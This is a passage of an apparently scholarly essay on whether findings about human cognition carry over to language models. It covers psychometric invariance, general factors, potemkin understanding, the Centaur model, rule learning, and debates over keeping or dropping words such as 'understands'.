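A table like this puts people and models on one scale, which makes sense only if the tests measure the same thing in both. Psychologists examine this with factor analysis. They start from the correlations between test scores and look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain them. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also do well on others, for instance, a factor for verbal ability might be the reason. The usual model is

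$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\tau} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}\boldsymbol{\eta} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of someone's test scores, and $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ is how much of each factor they have. The baselines, $\boldsymbol{\tau}$, are the scores we expect from someone at zero on every factor. The loadings, $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$, are how many points each score rises when a factor rises by one. Whatever the factors don't explain, such as luck or a knack for one test, goes into $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$.

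Suppose a reasoning test has a baseline of 50 and a loading of 10 for people, but a baseline of 70 and a loading of 2 for models. If we ignore luck, a person who scores 70 has an ability of 2, while a model with the same score has an ability of 0. At a score of 80, the person's ability is 3 and the model's is 5. Every score indicates the same ability in both groups only if $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ both match.

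This requirement is part of what psychologists call measurement invariance. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) explain that people with the same amount of a trait should be equally likely to get any given score, whichever group they belong to. A weaker version, configural invariance, requires only that the same questions go together in both groups. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), differences between the average scores of people and models can't be interpreted until the baselines and loadings also match.

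Researchers have mostly tested this with personality questionnaires, and models often fail. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two questionnaires to three models and concluded that the questionnaires didn't validly measure similar traits in models and people. Some models tend to agree with everything. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study of three models in which this tendency shifted answers by up to 1.5 points. Sühr and colleagues explain that this tendency can even make a model look normal, because a model that agrees it is both talkative and quiet gets a middling score for extraversion, close to the human average.

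*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes exceptions among models that answered as if they were particular people. Even when Gemma-4-31B-it was given only each person's demographic details, its answers grouped the same way people's did. Qwen 3.5 Plus matched less well. But this is only the weaker, configural kind of match, and the models were imitating people, so it doesn't show that they have humanlike personalities.

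Abilities may be easier to compare than personality, because test problems can have right answers. But a right answer shows only that the system solved that problem, while a reasoning score is supposed to predict how it will do on others. A profile of two models includes far too few systems to estimate baselines or loadings, so it can't show that GPT-5's reasoning score of 7 means what a 7 would mean for a person.

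### A general factor across language models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single general factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Language models show the same pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between tests in an early study of 29 models. It also reports that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in a larger set of models, which Ilić and Gignac analysed in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten tests.

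The same statistical pattern can have quite different causes, so finding a general factor in both people and models doesn't establish that they share a general intelligence. There is some evidence of a general factor in mice too. Krakauer notes that models aren't independent in the way that people in a study are. Later models are better than early ones at everything, models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers try to improve their scores on well-known tests. In his data, the general factor explained 90% of the variation between 19 models on five tests. When he removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, the figure fell to 77%.

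A factor found across systems also need not correspond to anything inside a single system. Suppose a hundred models each consisted of two programs that shared nothing, one for mathematics and one for French, and developers with more money improved both. Models that were good at mathematics would then tend to be good at French. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but it would reflect the developers' budgets, since no model had a mechanism that helped with both subjects. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more weights tended to score higher on the general factor, which is consistent with either a shared mechanism or an explanation like this one.

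Factor analysis can also miss anything all the systems share, because it uses only the differences between them. If every model scores zero on long-term storage, that test can't contribute to any factor, however important the missing ability is.

The general factor in models doesn't seem to be stable either. Krakauer found that the factor explained 92% of the variation on four tests among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason before answering. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialized, but acknowledges that the later group, with just four models, is too small to confirm a change in structure.

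He also removed the general factor from the five-test scores, and the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. The five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so the remaining scores have to roughly cancel out, which alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained are more interesting, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53). The tests in each pair may rely on shared mechanisms, but researchers would have to look inside the models to find out.

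### Profiles that change with each release

If an uneven profile were enough to make a cognitive kind, GPT-4 and GPT-5 might well belong to different kinds. Their total scores are 30 points apart, while GPT-5 is 43 points short of a full score. New models now appear every few months, each with different strengths and weaknesses, so a kind defined by such a profile might not last long enough to be useful.

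But a changing profile doesn't show that people and models have the same kind of cognition. A girl's abilities change enormously between the ages of 5 and 15, and we don't think her mind becomes a different kind. A future model could also get full marks for all ten abilities and still differ from people in mechanism, for example by adding the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

A profile is more useful when researchers can explain a particular gap and show that it persists. Models that don't change their weights in use will fail to learn permanently from a conversation, whatever its topic. That makes "systems that don't learn in use" a projectible category, at least for tests without external memory. It is much narrower than "AI cognition", and a person with H.M.'s amnesia would fit it only partly, because H.M. could still learn new skills. A model that kept updating its weights would fall outside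 the category, but what we had learned about the older models would still be true of them.

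## Carrying findings about people over to machines

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will expect her to recognize one too, and will usually be right, because the two abilities tend to go together in people. If people and language models share a cognitive kind, the same expectation should be reasonable for a model. Kinds have to be projectible, so we can test for a shared kind by checking whether finding one property of the human cluster in a model raises the probability that the model has the others.

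### What a correct definition tells us

Suppose 100 students and 100 language models each define a haiku and then try to pick out the haikus from a set of short poems. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented numbers | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Can define a haiku | 60 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Can pick out haikus, among those who can define one | 54 of 60 (90%) | 68 of 94 (72%) |
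| Can pick out haikus, among those who can't define one | 8 of 40 (20%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

P(applies | defines), the probability that someone who can define the concept can also apply it, is 90% for the students and 72% for the models. This difference alone might mean only that the models are worse at applying the concept, as younger students would be. A more useful comparison is how much a correct definition changes what we should expect. It raises the expected chance that a student can pick out haikus from 20% to 90%, but only from 67% to 72% for a model.

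We can also measure this by comparing how often those who can apply the concept define it correctly with how often the others do:

$$\frac{P(\text{defines}\mid\text{applies})}{P(\text{defines}\mid\text{doesn't apply})}$$

The ratio is about 5.5 for the students and 1.02 for the models. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a student can do the other task but almost no evidence that a model can, even though most of the models can do both.

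To test whether models that can define a concept are also better at applying it, we need enough models that can't define it to make a reliable comparison. It also helps to compare models of similar overall ability, since the two abilities could be linked for another reason, such as bigger models being better at everything. If models lack the link that people have between defining and applying, we can't infer that a model can apply a concept because it can define it. Models might still share other links between abilities with people, which we would have to test separately.

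### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied the link between defining a concept and applying it. They argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they can answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

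"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to judge whether examples fitted it, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

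The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging examples, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

A model might fail in this way because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no settled idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether it was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

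But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test of consistency. After answering a benchmark question correctly, each model wrote related questions, answered them, sometimes deliberately incorrectly, and then graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time on average across the models tested, with rates of 33% for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o. Training a model to reason may therefore remove one kind of inconsistency without removing another.

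The most serious objection is that the study didn't give the same tasks to people. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students can memorize definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues reply only with examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. So the study estimates how often models can apply a concept they have defined correctly, but it has no such estimate for people. We also can't use it to estimate how much a correct definition raises a model's chances of applying the concept, because the models got only about 13 of their 224 definitions wrong, too few to compare with the correct ones.

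Some tasks also made extra demands, such as requiring a model to write its example as a dialogue about friendship that included the word "gravity". For the biases, experts decided the correct answers by majority vote on Reddit posts, and a model could reasonably disagree with some of those answers. But neither problem explains why a model would reject its own example. Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether giving a definition was too easy a test. Even when they counted only models that had also judged several examples correctly, performance on further examples improved only modestly.

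Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the leading models of 2026, so we don't know how much of the problem remains. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar gap in small open models. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4% of questions about the mental states of characters in short stories, but predicted what the characters would do only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model must have tended systematically to choose the wrong one.

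Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2%, which suggests that it often had the information but didn't use it. On another set of stories, Qwen 2.5 7B did better on questions about how mental states changed than on questions about what they were. The link between recognizing a mental state and reasoning with it therefore varies across these models and tasks. Saxena and colleagues didn't test people either, but we would be surprised if a person nearly always knew what others believed but usually mispredicted what they would do.

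### A model trained on people's choices

Other researchers have tried to make models as humanlike as possible. In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in text form, with more than ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, or used a task from a new area.

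Predicting choices in new experiments is much harder than fitting old ones, and Centaur's success at it shows that the model learned regularities that hold across many tasks. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains that Binz and colleagues go further, treating the match in behaviour as a sign that the model's workings resemble human cognition and proposing Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind.

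This doesn't follow, because one can predict people's choices without choosing the way they do. A casino could learn from its records that gamblers raise their bets after losing, and use this to predict their next bets, without having any urge to win money back. Centaur could likewise learn how often people get the eighth digit of a list wrong, and give wrong digits at that rate while the correct digit was still in its context, whereas a person who gets the digit wrong has often forgotten it. We could test for this difference by asking for the digit again in a way that doesn't resemble a psychology experiment, since Centaur might then produce it.

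*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also tested Centaur, along with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. It reports that the models chose different goals from people when they directed their own learning. A model's good record in experiments where the psychologist sets the goal is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when it has to set its own.

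### Learning a hidden rule

In January 2026, The Brown Daily Herald brought wider attention to a Brown University study in *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*. In the study, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave models a task that psychologists had already given to people. The learner sees a few shapes of various colours and sizes, guesses which of them are "wudsy", finds out the right answers and moves on to the next few. The hidden rule might be "blue or small", or "the same colour as another object". Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only some combination of "and", "or" and "not". The others also needed comparisons between objects, or words such as "all" and "some".

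By the last quarter of each list, GPT-4 was labelling 98.7% of objects correctly on the simpler rules, compared with 93.2% for people. On the harder rules, the small open model Gemma 7B scored 78.4% and people scored 79.2%.

Similar scores don't show that people and models were considering similar rules, so Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. Its labels fitted the stated rule about 96% of the time, which makes its account of itself more reliable here than Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of carrying the 1. But the rules tended to be long lists of features. When the true rule was "blue or green", GPT-4's rule included green things and blue triangles or rectangles but left out blue circles. By the end, GPT-4 had found the true rule, or an equivalent one, for 44.1% of the simpler rules and none of the harder ones. The leading psychological model of the task, a program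 that builds rules from logical symbols and weighs them using Bayes's theorem, found 82.4% of the simpler rules and 22.7% of the harder ones. We don't know whether people's rules are more like GPT-4's or the program's, because the original experimenters couldn't get people to describe theirs precisely enough.

The program had been adjusted to fit human answers, so Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on those answers to give it the same advantage. They then compared Gemma with people on new lists of objects. Gemma's predictions accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how people labelled the objects, significantly more than the program's did. Its accuracy also fell at many of the same points as people's, presumably where a new object contradicted the best guess so far.

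Much of this likeness came from training on human answers. A version of Gemma trained on the correct answers instead was more accurate, but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers. Learning the rules was therefore enough to produce some of the likeness.

Gemma might still have learned only how people respond to each particular rule, so Loo and colleagues repeated the training without 20 of the 112 rules. Gemma matched people about as well on those 20 as it had when it was trained on them, but they were made of the same logical parts as the other 92. Training on human answers made almost no difference for a rule about which colour was in the minority, an idea that none of the 112 rules used. Even training on the minority rule helped little with a rule about the majority.

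A psychologist could therefore use the tuned model to predict how people will handle new combinations of familiar parts, but shouldn't expect it to work for new parts. The model also failed to learn the rule "same colour as another object", which people learned well.

### Cognitive cousins

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, makes a broader case that language models resemble human minds. On Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* in 2026, he called the models our cognitive cousins. Many cognitive scientists now think that much of what the brain does is prediction. If so, Sripada argues, any system that learns to predict well may develop some of the basic organization of the human mind, and we should expect to find it in language models too.

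Carroll brought up mistakes that no person would make, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Sripada replied that models take in tokens rather than letters, so this mistake shows little about how they think. Carroll then described a question that models had got wrong, which asks whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 500 feet away if you want your car washed. Sripada admitted that he had been about to give the wrong answer, "walk", himself.

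Sripada thinks that counting behavioural similarities and differences won't settle the matter. He would start with effects that psychologists can already explain, such as the trouble people have with nested sentences, and then look inside the model to see whether the same explanation holds. The approach is sensible, but he overstates some of the evidence. For example, he says that models show all the standard effects of list memory, but the experiments gave mixed results, and GPT-4.1 recalled the first and last words no better than the rest.

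Sripada's best evidence is about fast and slow thinking. In the Stroop task, people see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink color. Reading is automatic, so they have to overcome a habit, and they are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. His laboratory made a version for Gemma 2B, a small model trained only to predict text. Given "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", the model tends to continue with "red". The researchers then put a rule in front that swapped red and blue, so the model had to overcome its habit to answer correctly.

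Sripada says the model showed several effects seen in people, including worse performance when the rule and the habit conflicted. The researchers also traced separate causal pathways for the habit and the rule. Training that strengthened the habit had the expected effects. A very long rule, which would overload a person, hurt performance only when it conflicted with the habit.

The last result needn't mean that people and models share a particular mechanism. Any system with a strong habit and a weaker way of overriding it should show the same pattern, because when the two agree, the habit gives the right answer on its own. But the finding suggests that the model has this general arrangement, which nobody designed into it. Psychologists could reasonably use what they know about human habits to choose the next experiments on Gemma.

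Sripada also compares language models with production systems, an older way of modeling the mind. A production system has a shared record of the current situation and many if-then rules that read and change it, such as "if the kettle is empty, fill it". He thinks the layers of a language model work in a similar way. But he notes that a production system can carry out any computation, so this resemblance alone is very little help in predicting what a model will do.

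### Imitation or convergence

As with the memory effects, it is hard to tell whether a model has imitated people's answers or developed a similar process for reaching them. The psychologist Jake Russin, who wasn't involved in the hidden-rule study, made this point about it to The Brown Daily Herald. David Badre, who also wasn't involved, is more inclined to think the models rely on computations similar to people's.

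Imitation can also lead to convergence. The easiest way to predict what someone will write next may be to go through something like the same steps as the writer, much as an impressionist who learns how a politician argues can improvise a new speech. A model that began by copying might therefore end up with a similar process, so finding that a human pattern came from the training text wouldn't prove that the model was only copying.

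Whether a finding about people carries over to a model depends on how far the two are alike. A model whose process is similar to the human one should share its side effects as well as its answers, and should go wrong in similar ways when something interferes.

Reading times are a useful test because ordinary text doesn't record them. In Wendy Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, Richard Lewis describes using a model's attention to measure which earlier words it retrieves as it processes a sentence. These patterns predict how long people's eyes stay on particular words, although nobody trained the models to do this, so simple imitation of people's answers can't easily explain the result. But some words may be harder for both people and models because they are rare or far from the words they depend on, in which case the shared cause is partly the language itself. A stricter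 test would use sentences matched on these and similar factors to see whether the model's retrieval still predicts how long people look at each word.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal states. If one process produces several effects in people, weakening its counterpart in a model should weaken all of them. Suppressing Gemma's pathway for following the rule might make the model fail when the rule and the habit conflict, but leave its simple continuations and grammar unchanged. That result would support Sripada's account better than any score. If each humanlike effect instead depended on a different part of the network, the model would look more like a collection of separately learned imitations.

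A third option is to change the training data. Loo and colleagues did this in part when they trained Gemma on correct answers instead of human ones. A cleaner experiment would train a network from the start on material that people didn't write, such as computer-generated puzzles. If the network still showed human effects, it would be hard to call them imitation, but a null result would be harder to interpret because the network might lack the general skills the task requires.

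### Which findings to carry over

The link between defining a concept and using it seems the least safe to carry over from people to models. An examiner can save time by asking people for definitions, but anyone who wants to know whether a model can recognize a sunk cost should give it examples, including some it has written itself. Newer models may have closed the gap between the two abilities, but we would have to test how they use concepts to find out.

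Findings about which hidden rules are hard to learn are more promising. For rules made from "and", "or" and "not", the difficulty people have is a reasonable first guess at the difficulty models will have, although the model that closely matched people's order of mistakes was small and trained on human answers. Human results are a poor guide for rules about majorities or about how objects compare with one another.

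The effects of habit seen in people may carry over to models that answer immediately. A model that first writes out the rule and works through it has another way to override the habit, so the effects might shrink or disappear, as they might for a person who could write down each ink colour before answering. Sripada's results come from a small model that didn't have that option, so they may not hold for a current reasoning model.

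Findings about the limits of human memory usually shouldn't be applied to machines. Centaur can learn to give answers that reflect those limits, which makes it useful for planning experiments on people. But human digit spans are a poor guide to how much Centaur itself can retain.

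## Keeping, splitting or dropping words such as understanding

If only some findings about people carry over to language models, it is unclear whether we should keep using words like "understand" and "remember" for both, find new words for what models do, or stop using such words for models. Psychologists and philosophers first had this argument about people, because some ordinary mental words seem to cover several different things even within one person.

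### Emotions and concepts

In 1997 the philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that emotion is not a natural kind. Fear at a sudden loud noise is fast and automatic, and produces much the same facial expression in everyone. Guilt and envy can last for months and depend on complicated thoughts about other people. Griffiths concluded that findings about the first sort of state give us little reason to expect the same of the second. Two years later, Dominic Murphy and Stephen Stich built on Griffiths's work to propose that psychologists drop the term "emotion" from their theories. Machery (2009), in his précis of *Doing without Concepts*, makes the same proposal about "concept".

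By someone's concept of dogs, Machery means the information about dogs that she keeps in long-term memory and uses by default when she recognizes a dog, draws a conclusion about dogs or understands a sentence about them. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Most of us have at least three such bodies of information about dogs. We have a prototype (statistical knowledge of what dogs are typically like), a set of exemplars (knowledge of particular dogs, such as Fido) and a theory (knowledge of what causes dogs to be as they are).
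2. These contain different sorts of knowledge, and different mental processes often use them. They have little in common that psychologists had to discover by experiment.
3. Members of a natural kind share many scientifically important properties because of some causal mechanism. So concepts are not a natural kind.
4. Scientists should drop a term that fails to pick out a natural kind, unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
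5. The word "concept" encourages psychologists to waste effort looking for what all concepts share. Dropping it would cost little, because they could say "prototype", "exemplar" or "theory" instead.
6. So psychologists should drop it.

Machery's fourth step is practical advice about scientific vocabulary, and he isn't denying that we know things about dogs. He prefers giving this advice to arguing that nothing fits the definition of a concept, because that argument would depend on disputed theories of how words refer.

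Some of Machery's evidence comes from apparent contradictions. He and Selja Seppälä gave people pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Between 20% and 80% of people accepted both sentences, depending on the pair. Machery suggests that those who accepted both used their theory of tomatoes for one and their prototype for the other, though he grants that other explanations are possible.

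Critics have attacked several parts of Machery's argument. Jim Virtel and Gualtiero Piccinini replied that there is too little evidence that prototypes and exemplars work through distinct processes. In *A Response to Machery's Response*, Virtel says that Machery answered them by weakening his argument. *How to cut a concept?* (2010) argues that Machery's two main reasons don't entirely fit together. One is that all the interesting generalizations are about the separate types, and the other is that a single ability, such as categorizing, can rely on several of them. *Doing Without Concepts*, a review that shares its title with Machery's book, concludes that his evidence falls far short of supporting so drastic a step.

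Weiskopf (2020), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, accepts that concepts are varied but thinks this supports pluralism, not elimination. On this view, a broad kind can have useful subkinds, as adding does when one child uses several methods. Machery himself gives this some support. He reports that when people combine concepts, for example to work out what a "pet fish" would be like, a single process seems to use prototypes, exemplars and theories together. A psychologist who studies that process needs a word for everything that goes into it. But the reply works only if the broad kind helps answer some question that the narrower ones don't. Otherwise "concept" would be only a convenient label, like Rupert's "Bell Labs research".

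Besides keeping a word unchanged or dropping it, we can keep it but change our account of what it refers to. Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, discusses insight, the sudden solving of a problem after being stuck, often with an "aha!" feeling. Psychologists once looked for a special mechanism behind it, but several ordinary processes may be responsible, with the feeling coming from the sudden ease of the solution. We could then say that insight doesn't exist, that people have such moments but they are too varied to form a kind, or that insight is real but is the feeling rather than a way of solving problems. Whether pigeons have insight depends on which we choose, and Boyle thinks reasonable people could choose any of the three. Someone who studies problem-solving might prefer the second, which is close to Machery's view of concepts, while someone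 who studies the feeling might prefer the third.

### Starting from the human case

Boyle wants to keep asking whether animals and machines have our capacities, without using the human version to settle the answer in advance. She treats each capacity as an investigative kind, a group whose members researchers presume belong together for a reason they have yet to find.

Boyle's example is the polar bear. People first noticed big white bears in the Arctic and assumed they belonged together. Geneticists then grouped them by ancestry and interbreeding, and ecologists by their place in an ecosystem. The bears of the ABC Islands, which are brown, descend from both polar bears and brown bears and can breed with both. They count as polar bears in genetics but not in ecology. Both groupings explain something about the white bears people first noticed, so Boyle sees no need to choose one as the real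 meaning of "polar bear".

She applies this to mental simulation, or imagining how events might go. In people, it relies heavily on the hippocampus, which neither a cuttlefish nor AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has. Anyone who asks whether they simulate events already knows this, so the question must be about a broader kind. The human cases guide the search for that kind because they are what we set out to understand, and leaving them out would change the subject, but they don't determine what else can belong to it.

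We may find that a word such as "empathy" refers to one kind, several or none, and which kind matters depends on why we are asking. A medical researcher studying whether rats have empathy should look for biology like ours. Someone tracing how empathy evolved in our lineage should care more about how closely the animal is related to us. A language model would fail both tests, but it might still count as having empathy if our purpose is to predict how it responds to a distressed user.

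Boyle admits that it is hard to specify in advance which nonhuman cases a good candidate should include. The white bears set a fairly clear standard, but two researchers could start from the same human examples of understanding and disagree about how far to extend the category. Her proposal won't end such disputes, but it prevents either researcher from winning by citing a definition based only on people.

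### Proposals for language models

The proposal to recognize different modes of understanding comes from Mitchell and Krakauer's *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023), which surveyed the argument over whether these models understand language, and the situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) reports that they offered no definition of understanding and no way to evaluate it, but concluded that researchers need to define several modes and that a machine's might differ from ours. The proposal therefore does not yet include a criterion for judging whether a particular model understands. This is the main objection to it, because without a criterion we could credit any successful system with a mode of its own. *Understanding Understanding* instead proposes a single framework, which researchers adapt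 by changing the questions, answers and explanations they require. This forces people to specify what they mean by understanding, though they could still argue about which questions to ask.

Beckmann and Queloz do offer a criterion, since they identify their three tiers by how a model organizes information internally. For a lease, the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, might be a feature that responds to "tenant", "lessee" and "the person renting the flat" alike. A model with state-of-the-world understanding would connect this tenant to this flat and register that she has moved out. A model with principled understanding would use a general rule, not memorized cases, to work out when any lease ends. They think findings about models' internal workings make it increasingly hard to maintain that models only imitate, if we interpret those findings with a theory of understanding.

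A model with a good circuit for one subject may lack one for another. Even where it has a good circuit, it may produce an answer from a memorized shortcut instead. The tiers therefore seem better suited to classifying particular pieces of processing than whole models.

*From task structures to world models* (2023) introduces a separate term, "instrumental knowledge", for the knowledge it attributes to language models. It defines this knowledge by a set of abilities with language and tasks, and suggests that it may be a new kind. The paper contrasts instrumental knowledge with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have, and examines how far it includes models of the world. This may involve a trade-off, because a structured model of the world is demanding to use and a system can often do common tasks without one.

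But people have instrumental knowledge too. Someone may fill in their tax return correctly every year without knowing why the information is required. And if a language model's instrumental knowledge can include some modelling of the world, it may overlap with worldly knowledge. The two terms could be useful for describing what a person or a machine knows about a particular subject, but they don't separate people from machines.

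In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor argues that biologists who write that fruit flies or bacteria "decide" mean it literally, in the same sense as when they say it of people. Much of her case rests on mathematical models that scientists have extended from people to other creatures. One such model treats a decision as noisy evidence building up to a threshold, and it fits both people judging which way a cloud of dots is moving and fruit flies choosing between smells.

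Her argument is mainly about living things. If we applied her criterion to language models, some psychological words might apply literally before others did. The induction heads that fit a leading model of human recall would be candidates for literally recalling something. Nobody has a comparable mathematical model of how people understand a contract, so the criterion could not yet justify using "understands" literally. A serious objection is that the same equation can describe very different things. A weight bouncing on a spring and a current in an electrical circuit can follow the same equation, but the word "bounces" describes only the weight.

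Some mental words also seem to require a particular mechanism. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) gives the example of aphantasia, in which people report little or no mental imagery. They can still do tasks that usually involve it, such as judging whether one object is a rotated version of another, though they tend to be slower and more accurate. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. The paper calls concepts like imagery "deep" and contrasts them with "shallow" ones such as belief, which depend less on how a system works.

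Pragmatic accounts tie the use of mental words to their usefulness. If you see someone running towards a bus stop, supposing that she wants to catch the bus helps you predict that she will wave at the driver, even though you can't see into her mind. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think talk of what a model "knows" or "expects" can be justified in the same way, since it helps us phrase requests and explain errors. They don't extend this to every complex machine, because physical models are more useful for tasks such as landing a rover on Mars. They also allow that scientists may want more from such a description, such as a fit with accepted theories of the brain, so a description that is acceptable in everyday use could be unacceptable in a scientific paper.

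Usefulness can come from our own habits, though, rather than from anything in the machine. In the 1960s people attributed understanding to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, because of superficial cues. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that better conversation might only strengthen this effect. Van Dijk and colleagues also count consolation as a possible benefit, and someone may well be comforted by believing that a chatbot cares about her even if the belief has no predictive value.

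We should decide about cognitive kinds only by what is useful for prediction and explanation, which we can check. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes how Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending-machine business in its offices. At one point the model wrote that it would deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who took this as an intention and expected the delivery would have been wrong.

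### "The model understands the contract"

Suppose a manager gives a language model the lease on her company's office. The model correctly explains that the company must give three months' notice, and she says, "The model understands the contract." What this entitles her to expect depends on how we use the word. We have at least four choices:

- **One word.** "Understands" means the same for the model as for a solicitor who has read the lease.
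- **Two words.** People understand contracts, while models have something else, such as instrumental knowledge.
- **A broad word with subkinds.** Both understand, in the sense that a single body of information about the lease guides their answers to many different questions, but human and machine understanding differ in other ways.
- **No word.** We report only the results, for instance that the model correctly answered 47 of 50 questions about notice periods.

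In the table, a policy licenses a prediction if it gives her a reason to make that prediction, and blocks it if she would need a further test first.

| Prediction about the model | One word | Two words | Broad word with subkinds | No word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will answer more questions like those it got right | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| If someone changes the notice period, its advice about when to move out will change too | Licensed | Blocked | Licensed | Blocked |
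| It will correctly apply a clause that it has just explained | Licensed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| It will know the terms next week without seeing the lease again | Licensed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A long series of superseded terms may confuse it about the current one | Blocked | Licensed | Licensed | Blocked |

The one-word policy supports the most predictions, but some of them are wrong. Models have often failed to apply ideas that they had defined correctly, and a model with fixed weights won't know the lease next week unless the product saves it somewhere. The manager also gets no warning about superseded terms under this policy, because a careful solicitor with the lease in front of her would look for the latest version. Under the second and third policies, the manager can base that warning on findings about interference in other models, although newer models may have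 less trouble.

Using two words keeps the manager from expecting too much, but it also discards some inferences that may be sound. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude changed some of its answers but not the language it wrote in, which partly supports the prediction about changing the notice period. Someone relying on the broad word would therefore need to check how many of a model's answers change together.

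A broad sense of "understands" must also exclude some systems if it is to be informative. We can predict a chess computer's moves by saying that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that a concept of belief broad enough to include the chess computer would tell us little about people or language models, whose belief-like states cover far more subjects and combine in new ways. "Understands" would also tell us little if it applied to any program that could find the notice period in a lease.

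Dropping the word sounds like the most scientific option, and Lin recommends something close to it. He would describe what a model can do in functional terms and not treat fluent writing as evidence of beliefs or desires. He criticizes publishers' policies that describe AI as unable to replicate "human creative and critical thinking", because they treat such thinking as a single ability that a system either has or lacks. He would instead ask which tasks are involved and how reliably the system does them.

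But a list of results doesn't remove the need for categories. To use the 47 correct answers, the manager must assume that the next question is the same kind as the earlier ones, and a question about subletting may not be. Boyle makes a similar point about psychologists who want to ask about mechanisms instead of capacities, since it can be just as hard to agree on whether two creatures share a mechanism.

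Machery could also say that psychologists lose little by dropping "concept" because they already have three good replacements. Nobody has equally well-tested replacements for "understands" as applied to language models, though a new set of machine kinds might eventually provide them. Until then, keeping the broad word and dividing it into subkinds seems best wherever tests support what the subkinds are supposed to share. Where tests don't support this, two separate words would be more accurate. The manager would also need to know which subkind was meant, since most people who hear "understands" will think of a person.

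### Banning the word

Suppose two lawyers disagree about the manager's claim. David Chalmers proposed a test for whether such a dispute is only about a word, and Boyle applies it to research on animals and machines. We forbid the disputed word and see whether the lawyers can find another sentence they disagree about that was part of the original dispute.

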